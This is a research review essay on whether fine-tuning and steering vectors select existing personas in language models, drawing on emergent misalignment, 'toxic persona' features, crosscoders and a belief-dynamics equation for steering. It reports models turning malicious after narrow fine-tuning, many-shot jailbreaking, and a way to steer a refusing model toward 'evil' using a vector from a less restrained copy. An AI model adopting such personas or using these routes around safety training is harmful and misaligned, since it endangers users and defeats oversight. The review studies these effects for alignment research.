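When Lu and colleagues steered base models along the Assistant Axis, the models wrote as therapists and consultants, characters already present in pretraining text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general theory of AI assistants that accounts for such findings. If this theory is right, fine-tuning a model on a trait mostly changes which existing character it plays, and the selection reading would hold for weight-difference vectors. Studies comparing models' internal features before and after fine-tuning have found that fine-tuned models reuse many of the base model's features but also have some that the base model seems to lack.

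### The persona selection model

A base model has to predict what the people in a text will say and do, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. These include real people, fictional characters and the AI systems of science fiction. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read. Marks and colleagues describe this as updating a probability distribution over personas. Each training example, a prompt with a response, is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Personas that would have given the response become more probable, and the others less probable. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can shift the Assistant's character further.

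The idea is not new. The three writers credit it to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, both in 2022, and to Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, among others.

The persona account explains some odd results about how training generalises. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also expressed a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another model, which they had trained to use archaic bird names, answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. On the persona account, someone who secretly adds security holes to code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. Experiments have also confirmed the account's prediction that the effect disappears if the user asks for insecure code, because writing it is then no evidence of malice.

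Marks and colleagues say that later training teaches some new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools, as well as selecting from what pretraining left. They cite mixed evidence on how much else is new. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seem to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

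They also think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights existing hypotheses about who is writing. In one test, the prompt was a user's message about flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The message broke off just before the result. Claude completed it with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Claude was completing the user's words, so training had affected more than the Assistant's own lines.

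The main caveat to the evidence for reuse is that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that later training creates. If so, researchers would find mostly old features even in a model with many new ones.

### Three claims about reuse

"Fine-tuning reuses existing features" can mean several things. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of directions:

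h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and fⱼ is how strongly that feature is active on the current token. Fine-tuning could add directions, change when and how strongly existing ones are active, or change what later layers do in response. These possibilities need different tests:

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The features are old | The direction also helps explain the base model's hidden states | It explains only the fine-tuned model's states |
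| Their strengths are new | The same text activates the feature more or less than before | Activation is unchanged |
| Their connections to behaviour are new | Steering along the direction changes the fine-tuned model's behaviour but not the base model's | Steering has the same effect in both |

On the selection reading, fine-tuning changes how strongly features are active, but the features and their connections already exist from pretraining. If fine-tuning built the connections, a steering vector could select the trait in the fine-tuned model but would do nothing in the base model, because adding a vector to hidden states doesn't change the weights.

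### The "toxic persona" feature

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning changes the strength of existing features comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and on insecure code. Each dataset had 6,000 examples. The models then answered 44 unrelated questions, and a judge model checked the answers for malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts. Every wrong-answer dataset produced broad misalignment, while the matching correct answers did not. For example, a model trained only on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

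To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They recorded each feature's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They steered with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten features stood out for their effect on misalignment.

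The researchers named the strongest feature, number 10 in the ranking, the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining-style documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The increase in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

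The feature's strength rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for sarcastic fictional characters. Different features led to different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase them. No single feature produced the same pattern of behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence that fine-tuning combines features than that it selects one ready-made evil character.

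Reinforcement learning provides a separate argument because a reward is only a single number for each response, whereas a set of 6,000 written answers could carry a lot of information about a malicious character. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers and still got broad misalignment. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Nobody had shown them such a character's answers, so their malicious manner must have come largely from the original model.

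Still, the study's method cannot measure how much of the change was new. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text can describe a fine-tuned model only with features it learned from that text. Anything else ends up in its reconstruction error, which this method does not examine. The steering was also all done in models that already had some assistant training. One version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned just as easily, so safety training is not the source of the effect, but that version was not a base model.

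Choosing features by their descriptions adds to the streetlight problem. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same general method and cancels out features that change only because of the training subject. It then selects among the remaining features by hand, prioritizing those whose descriptions mention, for example, harmful content, uncensored personas or mockery. This step would probably exclude a new feature with no clear description.

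### Persona directions during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with persona vectors, the difference-in-means vectors described earlier. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, system prompts, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on suitable data can all strengthen or weaken the directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. If prompting and fine-tuning both act through the same direction, fine-tuning probably didn't need to build a separate mechanism for the trait.

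Chen and colleagues also broke these vectors down into sparse autoencoder features. The "evil" vector separated into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each of which is active on pretraining text about that subject. The features therefore seem to come from pretraining, but the vector is another case of combining them.

To test whether fine-tuning depends on a direction, researchers can block it and see whether the model still learns the trait. This gives stronger evidence than showing that the model moves along the direction during fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning, the model read the same responses twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the same speaker as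 cautious. The difference in hidden states therefore came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted the four main directions of this difference in each of four subject areas. The sets overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

After ordinary fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the hidden states throughout training, the figure fell to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. When Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model without fine-tuning it, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

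This is good evidence that the fine-tuning worked through directions the model already had. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The model may have learned little from the bad examples, so the result doesn't show that these directions are responsible only for the spread to other subjects. Nadaf also notes that the directions came from an instruct model, which leaves open whether pretraining produced them.

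Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead of the hidden states barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the intervention and 26.7% without it. So a direction that matters in activation space does not necessarily matter as a direction of change in the weights.

### Testing a base model's features on its instruct version

The studies so far looked for features connected with one kind of behaviour. Sparse autoencoder transfer asks more generally whether an instruct model still uses the base model's features. Researchers train an autoencoder on the base model's hidden states and then apply it to those of the instruct model. One measure of success is the fraction of variance unexplained:

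FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h, and h̄ is the average hidden state. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average. Researchers can also replace h with ĥ while the model runs and measure how much worse its next-token predictions become. For both measures, the baseline is an autoencoder trained on the instruct model itself.

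In an early test, the 2024 post *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that autoencoders trained on the base model worked about as well on the instruct model as the instruct model's own, for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model. They did not transfer on the first version of Gemma 2B. They also failed on a few hidden states with unusual norms, such as those for the token that begins a text. These hidden states made up less than 1% of the total but caused errors that spread to the rest.

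*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) repeated the test on six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at three depths. Switching from web text to chat text on the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching to the instruct model added only another 2–3%.

The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If so, transfer in Qwen may be good partly because its base model had already learned from assistant-style text.

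How well autoencoders transfer can also depend on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in the tokens of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base model transferred well at five layers ranging from 1 to 23, but clearly less well at layer 27, the deepest tested.

Galichin and colleagues tested whether transfer is good only because fine-tuning barely changes the hidden states. They gave the base and instruct models identical web text and kept the tokens on which the two models' hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift, in which the model keeps its old features but they activate in different places.

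So the strengths had changed, but the evidence that no new features were involved is weaker. On these tokens, the autoencoder's squared error was still 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' states. An error that large could easily include directions that the base model didn't have.

Overall variance explained may barely change even when fine-tuning adds an important feature. If a new feature accounts for 1% of the variance, missing it completely raises a base-model autoencoder's FVU by only 0.01, even if the feature determines whether the model refuses a request. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which also found nearly complete transfer, suggests that fine-tuning may mostly reweight old features while adding some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction.

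Good reconstruction can also make a concept created by fine-tuning look as if it came from pretraining. These autoencoders describe each hidden state with 100 of 65,536 features, and specifying which 100 takes about 1,075 bits, not counting their strengths. With so much freedom, an autoencoder can approximate a new direction by combining many directions learned in pretraining.

Refusal shows how hard the result can be to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the instruct model's refusal direction from features of the base-model autoencoder. The best 64 features gave a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the original, which covers only about 26% of its squared length. Yet removing the rebuilt direction weakened refusals about as much as removing the original did, so the part made of base-model features was enough to control the behaviour. However, only 5 of these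 features were also among the 64 that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the base model, so fine-tuning had changed what activated most of them.

### Old directions with new effects

A feature can already exist in a pretrained model but have no effect on a behaviour until fine-tuning connects the two. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found an example in backtracking, where a model stops in the middle of its reasoning and tries another approach. They identified a direction in the hidden states of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Adding this direction caused backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, but not in the base model itself.

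Galichin and colleagues cite this study as a case of fine-tuning amplifying a direction that already induces backtracking. But adding the direction to the base model did not induce backtracking, which amplification alone doesn't explain. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning used an existing representation to build a new circuit (a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour). They also suspect that this direction is only one of several involved.

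A trait could work the same way. The base model might have a direction that represents flattery in text it reads but doesn't affect whether the model itself flatters anyone, until assistant training connects the two. A sycophancy vector would then work only in the instruct model, even though its direction came from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found vectors that work in base models, which is evidence against this for the traits they tested, at least when the model is writing about a character.

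A feature also has incoming connections from the components that activate it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines these connections in three separately fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Earlier work had found similar misalignment directions in such copies, but the copies could still have learned different mechanisms, with different attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) writing to the same direction. The paper therefore considers separately whether the same heads recur, whether they affect behaviour, and whether they do the same job in each copy.

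### Features found only in instruct models

To look for new features directly, researchers need a tool that learns from both models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the base and instruct models' hidden states for the same text. Each feature has a single activation, fⱼ, but a separate direction for each model:

h(base) ≈ b(base) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

h(chat) ≈ b(chat) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

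If a feature matters only to the instruct model, its base direction should shrink to length zero. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, compared the two lengths with a score:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

If the chat and base lengths are both 2, the result is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If the chat length is 2 and the base length is 0, the result is 1 and the feature counts as "chat-only".

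In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its instruct version. Most of the 3,176 features (4.3%) that appeared to be chat-only were artefacts of how the crosscoder learns.

The standard version has an L1 penalty that grows with each feature's activation and with the length of its directions. If a feature contributes only a little to the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, even though the base model uses the feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

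The crosscoder can also split one shared feature in two. At activation f, a shared feature with length 1 in each model has a penalty of f × (1 + 1). A chat-only copy and a base-only copy, each of length 1, have the same total penalty, f × 1 + f × 1, so the penalty doesn't steer training toward the correct description, a single shared feature. The crosscoder had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts, so fine-tuning seems to have put an existing direction to a new use.

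To detect both problems, they took each chat-only direction and asked how well it explained the base model's hidden states. They chose the scale β that minimises

Σ‖β · f · d(chat) − h(base)‖²

and divided it by the corresponding value for the instruct model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the instruct model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models use it equally. Calculating this separately for the part of the base states that the crosscoder had rebuilt and the part it had missed showed which of the two problems was responsible.

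They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their size. Under this rule, a split feature takes up two places and a shared one takes up only one. The table shows how many features each version labelled as new, and what share of those had a ratio above 0.6 and so were probably not new:

| Models compared | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
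|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and instruct | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and instruct | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B instruct, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

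In Gemma, the better method left 134 new features, or 0.18% of the dictionary. Marks and colleagues cite this study when they state that under 1% of features are specific to later training.

That percentage depends on the threshold. If a feature counts as chat-specific when both ratios are below 0.4, the BatchTopK crosscoder has 979 such features, or 1.3%. With a threshold of 0.6, it has 2,035, or 2.8%. With a threshold of 0.2, it has 301, compared with only 13 for the L1 version. BatchTopK removed false discoveries, but it also found more features that really were specific to the instruct model.

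### How much the new features matter

A small share of the features can still have a large effect. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's hidden states, passed the result through the instruct model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the instruct model's. They used the 3,176 features that looked most chat-specific in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Adding the top half of these, about 2% of the whole dictionary, closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the bottom half.

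This overstates what the features could do by themselves, because the later layers came from the instruct model and already had any connections that fine-tuning added. Even so, a change in 2% of features may not be a small change in the model.

Counting features also leaves out whatever the crosscoder didn't capture. Over full responses, adding the instruct model's reconstruction error to the rebuilt base states closed slightly more of the gap than using all of the crosscoder's chat features did. Much of the difference between the models was therefore missing from the dictionary.

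Crosscoders may also miss new features. Only a limited number of features can be active, so training favours one that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the instruct model alone. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that this bias towards shared features hides the effects of narrow fine-tuning, and adds a training objective based on the difference between the two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves some features for each model in advance. Minder and colleagues had tried letting each model choose its active features independently. They got more chat-only features, but more of these were split copies, and the number that passed their checks did not rise.

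The bias matters most for traits, because fine-tuning on extraverted dialogue is much more like the narrow medical training in the table than like full assistant training. The zero for medical training is consistent with narrow fine-tuning adding no features, but a standard crosscoder might also give zero if the training had added a few.

A crosscoder also can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in new situations, which Minder and colleagues consider a significant limitation. The label "chat-specific" therefore covers either kind of feature, and this is the distinction that matters most for deciding between selection and creation.

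About 40% of the chat-specific features are mainly active on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Others concern refusals, requests for summaries, answer length, and questions about the model's own experiences. One responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" These features mostly concern an assistant's job and identity, and none of the examples is a general personality trait such as extraversion. The absence of such traits is what one would expect if models learn them from text about people.

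A sycophancy vector from an instruct model could draw on both pretraining and later training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a usable sycophancy direction very early in pretraining, so the flattering tone probably dates from then. But one of the chat-specific features is active when the user states something false, which is when a sycophantic assistant has to choose between agreeing with the user and correcting them. The instruct model's response to a user's mistake may therefore depend partly on a feature that later training created or first put to this use.

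## Steering as a change in the probability of existing concepts

According to the persona selection model, training an assistant mostly changes which of the language model's existing characters is most probable. A steering vector might do the same while the model runs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) expresses this selection reading as an equation. On their account, a vector adds no new concept and only changes how probable each concept is before the model takes the prompt into account.

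### The belief model

The account starts from the assumption that a language model's output is a mixture. Pretraining has taught the model many concepts, such as a psychopathic speaker and an ordinary one, and its answer y to a prompt x averages over them:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x)

The sum runs over all concepts c. Here p(y | c) is the probability that a speaker who fits concept c would answer y, and p(c | x) is the probability of concept c given the prompt x, which Bigelow and colleagues call the model's belief in c.

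They then reduce the concepts to two, the target concept c and its complement c′, which covers everything else. Bayes' rule gives the odds of one against the other:

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The ratio p(c)/p(c′) is the prior odds, or how far the model leans towards c before it reads the prompt. The other ratio measures how much better c explains the prompt than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If o(c | x) stands for the odds on the left, then

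log o(c | x) = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

Examples in the prompt change the last term. Suppose the prompt contains N questions, each already answered as a psychopath would answer. Concept c fits all N answers and c′ fits none, so an ideal reasoner would gain the same amount of evidence from each. Language models gain less from each further example. Earlier work found that a model's excess error on the nth example is about A·n^(−α), and adding this up over N examples gives

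A·1^(−α) + A·2^(−α) + … + A·N^(−α) ≈ γN^(1−α)

with γ = A/(1 − α). If α is 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples provide twice as much evidence.

Steering changes the prior odds. Here the account assumes that a hidden state h is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that the log-odds of c can be read from it with a linear formula, d·h + k, where d is the direction for c and k is a constant. Adding the direction with strength m gives

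d·(h + m·d) + k = d·h + k + m‖d‖²

The log-odds rise by m‖d‖² whatever the prompt was. Because this shift doesn't depend on the prompt, Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior and not as evidence. Writing a for ‖d‖² and b for the log prior odds without steering, they arrive at

log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

In practice, the value of a is estimated from behaviour, because a difference-in-means vector only approximates d. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log o)), converts the log-odds back into a probability. What a psychopathic speaker would say is determined entirely by p(y | c), which is not part of the equation and which the vector does not change.

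### Why behaviour can change suddenly

Suppose the prior odds of a trait are 1 to 99, so the model shows it 1% of the time. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1/99, or about −4.6. Adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20.

| Added to the log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| 6 | 403 to 99 | 80% |
| 9 | 8,103 to 99 | 99% |

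Each step adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the probability rises by 16, then 63, then about 18 percentage points. A researcher who increased the steering strength steadily would therefore see the probability change slowly, then rapidly, then slowly again.

Examples and steering add up in the equation, so one can replace the other. The trait becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens after

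N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

examples. With the same prior, and with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the unsteered model needs about 21 examples. A vector that adds 3 to the log-odds reduces this to about 3, and one that subtracts 3 raises it to about 58. Close to the threshold, a little steering has a large effect. With 12 examples in the prompt, the unsteered model shows the trait 24% of the time, and adding 2 to the log-odds brings this to 70%.

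This would explain many-shot jailbreaking (Anil et al., 2024), in which a prompt contains many examples of an assistant behaving badly. The first examples have little effect, but as more are added, the model abruptly starts to follow them.

### How well the equation predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five persona datasets covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each contains 1,000 items of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", which the model answers yes or no. The prompts contained 0 to 128 examples already answered in line with the persona. They tested 25 different numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths, and for each combination they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sets of examples.

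They then fitted a, b, γ and α to most of these 725 averages and predicted the rest, holding out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time. Predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five datasets. The correlation was also 0.98 for a Qwen model and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 0.97 for a Gemma model. The equation also predicted how many examples it would take to make the persona's answer the more likely one, with correlations of 0.97 in the smaller Llama, 0.97 in Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. For traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was lower, at 0.87.

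All four are instruct models, so even a perfect fit would leave open whether the concepts came from pretraining.

### What the fit proves

Four numbers reproduce 725 averages, so they summarize the behaviour well. But the held-out strengths usually lay between strengths used for fitting, and the probabilities rose smoothly from near 0 to near 1. Many S-shaped formulas would do well on such data. The score of 0.98 would be more informative if it were compared with the score of a rival formula, such as one in which steering changes how much each example counts.

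The S-shape also isn't specific to concepts. A language model scores each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities with an exponential rule. With two possible answers, the probability of one is exactly the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Any vector that adds a fixed amount to that difference will produce the curve, even if it created the trait.

The design of the questionnaire provides better evidence for selection. Someone with the persona would answer yes to half the statements and no to the other half. A vector that only made "yes" more likely would gain on one half what it lost on the other, leaving the average at 50%. To push the average towards 100%, the same vector must make "yes" more likely after some statements and "no" more likely after others, so the later layers must combine it with the model's representation of each statement. The vector therefore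 relies on the model's existing ability to distinguish statements a psychopath would endorse from those they would reject. That rules out pure creation for these five personas, though the model could still be combining several simpler concepts.

The equation fails at larger strengths. The log-odds should keep rising with m, but the probability of the persona's answer fell back to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers a likely reason. Transformers rescale the hidden state before producing their output, so a large enough vector outweighs everything else in that state and alone determines the output. The model then gives every statement the same answer, which matches the persona's exactly half the time.

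Under the equation, a vector also shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt, but the equation was fitted only to averages over many prompts. The effect on individual prompts can be quite different. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector had the reverse of its intended effect.

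Limiting the equation to two concepts is also an assumption made before any data were collected. With only c and c′, any probability the target gains must come from a single alternative that groups all other concepts together. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) looked at six emotions instead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rated, after every sentence, how happy, sad or angry the story was. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closer two emotions were in a map built from the model's ratings, the more steering one affected the other (r = 0.65). To cover such cases, the equation would need a separate term for the vector's effect on each concept.

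### Shuffled labels

The most awkward result for the selection reading comes from a task where the equation again fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. Bigelow and colleagues had Llama label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the labels swapped so that each stood for a different sentiment. They made a vector from the difference between the swapped and the normal labelling. The model needed many more examples for this task than for the personas.

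The model is unlikely to have learned this particular swap as a concept during pretraining. If the equation fits just as well without such a concept, a good fit cannot show that the model had one.

The account could still hold if the model has a broader concept, such as "the labels don't mean what they usually mean", and the examples supply the details. In that case, the vector would select only part of the behaviour. The need for many examples fits this explanation, since the usual meanings of the words would count against any swap. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models the size of GPT-3 eventually adopted reversed sentiment labels from examples, while smaller models could not. Prompts without examples would help test the explanation, because a vector that produced the correct swap on its own would have to encode the mapping itself.

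The word "prior" can also make the account sound stronger than it is. The number b is fitted to behaviour, and the equation can assign a value to any behaviour the model ever shows, whether or not a single concept lies behind it. Bigelow and colleagues write that no amount of steering will help if a model doesn't represent a concept. They offer this as one possible reason why steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, a small model. The others are that the model represents the concept in a non-linear way, or that their method produced poor vectors. Without an independent check that the model represents the concept, a failure to steer isn't evidence for or against the account.

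### From yes-or-no answers to free text

The same curve also appears in free text, a broader measure of a trait than a persona's yes-or-no answers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the curve from a simplified model of next-word prediction, then steered eleven language models, including base models, towards concepts such as joy, depression and evil. A judge model decided whether each response showed the concept, and the share that did mostly followed an S-shape as steering strength increased. The exceptions included cases where punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the text became incoherent.

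As the steering strength rose, the concept as a whole became steadily more probable, but most individual words related to it peaked in probability and then declined, until a handful of words dominated. For evil, the most probable words at a very high strength included "horrifying" and "murderous".

Other work found departures from the curve. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests whether steering effects on multiple-choice questions carry over to open-ended answers. They did for sycophancy, where the average score rose from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. The belief equation cannot produce that result, because reversing the sign of m has to reverse the effect. In Yap's 35-billion-parameter model, moderate steering towards tool use made the agent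 perform worse, and stronger steering shifted it into a new, stable way of working. The equation is best read as describing moderate steering of traits whose vectors already work.

### Can a vector raise only what is already possible?

If steering multiplies existing odds, a trait with a probability of zero should stay at zero. Language models give every token some probability, so no behaviour is strictly impossible, but rarer behaviours should need larger shifts. A behaviour with a prior probability of one in a million has log-odds of −13.8, and raising it to 50% takes three times as large a shift in log-odds as for a behaviour with a prior of 1%. If the text becomes incoherent before the vector produces that shift, steering cannot elicit the trait in practice.

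*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compared unsteered and steered scores for 53 traits in two instruct models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Traits that the models already showed without steering, such as resourcefulness when working on a task, hardly changed. The largest gains were for styles that assistants normally avoid, including hyperbole and sycophancy. The belief equation predicts part of this, since adding 3 to the log-odds raises a trait from 17% to 80%, but raises one at 95% only to 99.7%. However, any score with a maximum would show the same ceiling, so the pattern isn't evidence for this equation over others.

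The gpt-oss model refused to write the example responses needed to build an "evil" vector, so the usual method could not steer it toward that trait. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a less restrained fine-tuned version of the same model and added it to the original, which raised the average score for evil to as much as 62 out of 100. A model can therefore be steered toward a trait that it refuses to show when prompted. On the belief account, safety training had lowered the trait's prior odds without removing the concept, which seems likely for a model whose training data includes so many villains. But the vector might have carried something that the extra fine-tuning had added. The study also didn't test random vectors of the same length as a control.

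### Which traits steer well

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026) reports a broader test. Its 36 traits are writing styles, which makes it easier to judge how familiar each one is. The researchers built persona vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and searched for the best layer and strength for each trait, aiming for an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100. They then measured how strongly the steered text showed the style.

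Six styles were among the ten most steerable in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least steerable in both: tweets, screenplays, rhyme, question-and-answer format, third-person perspective and conditional sentences. Steering toward emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and steering toward onomatopoeia only in Llama.

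The researchers suggest that the models commonly use the successful styles, which affect the whole text, whereas the unsuccessful ones are less conventional and affect only parts of it, as rhyme affects the ends of lines. The point about common styles resembles the belief model's prediction, in which familiar traits start from higher prior odds.

Familiarity with a style doesn't explain well why some styles steered badly. Third-person narration and conditional sentences are common in ordinary writing, and the web text used to train models includes plenty of tweets and screenplays. The study did not measure how often each style occurs in the training data. The vectors came from the models' own prompted responses, so the models could produce even the styles that steered badly. Steering toward tweet style had a much stronger effect in both models on the study's writing tasks than on short general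 questions, although their familiarity with tweets was the same in both settings.

Bas and Novak found an even clearer gap between knowing and steering. They compared vectors with prompts for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, and a judge scored how well the answers fitted each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
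| Types of character, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The model could imitate Marie Curie when prompted, but a vector could not make it do so reliably. The high score for personality traits needs some caution because steering cut the average coherence score across all behaviours from about 88 to 49, so some of the text that counted as extraverted or neurotic was probably not very coherent.

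Rarity doesn't explain steerability either. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tests steering on nine topics by changing which of a model's many specialised subnetworks process the text. Neither the rarity nor the distinctiveness of a topic's words predicted how well the topic could be steered. Religion responded most strongly, although its words were already more probable before steering than those of most other topics.

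A more convincing explanation is that steerable traits affect the whole text. Formality can influence almost any word, so it suits a vector that pushes constantly in one direction. A rhyme needs a push only at the end of a line, and towards a sound that depends on an earlier line. An imitation of Marie Curie needs to mention radium in one sentence and Paris in another. A prompt stays available throughout the response, so the model can draw different things from it as they become relevant. This explanation is less convincing for third-person perspective, which runs through a whole text, yet steering still worked poorly for it.

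### Low odds or a weak vector

The belief equation suggests why a list of which traits steer well and which steer badly cannot show whether steering vectors select trait representations or create them. A trait may steer badly because its prior odds, b, are low, or because the vector has little effect per unit of strength, a. If two traits each have a probability of 1% before steering, then at strength m = 2 a trait with a = 1 reaches only 7%, while one with a = 3 reaches 80%.

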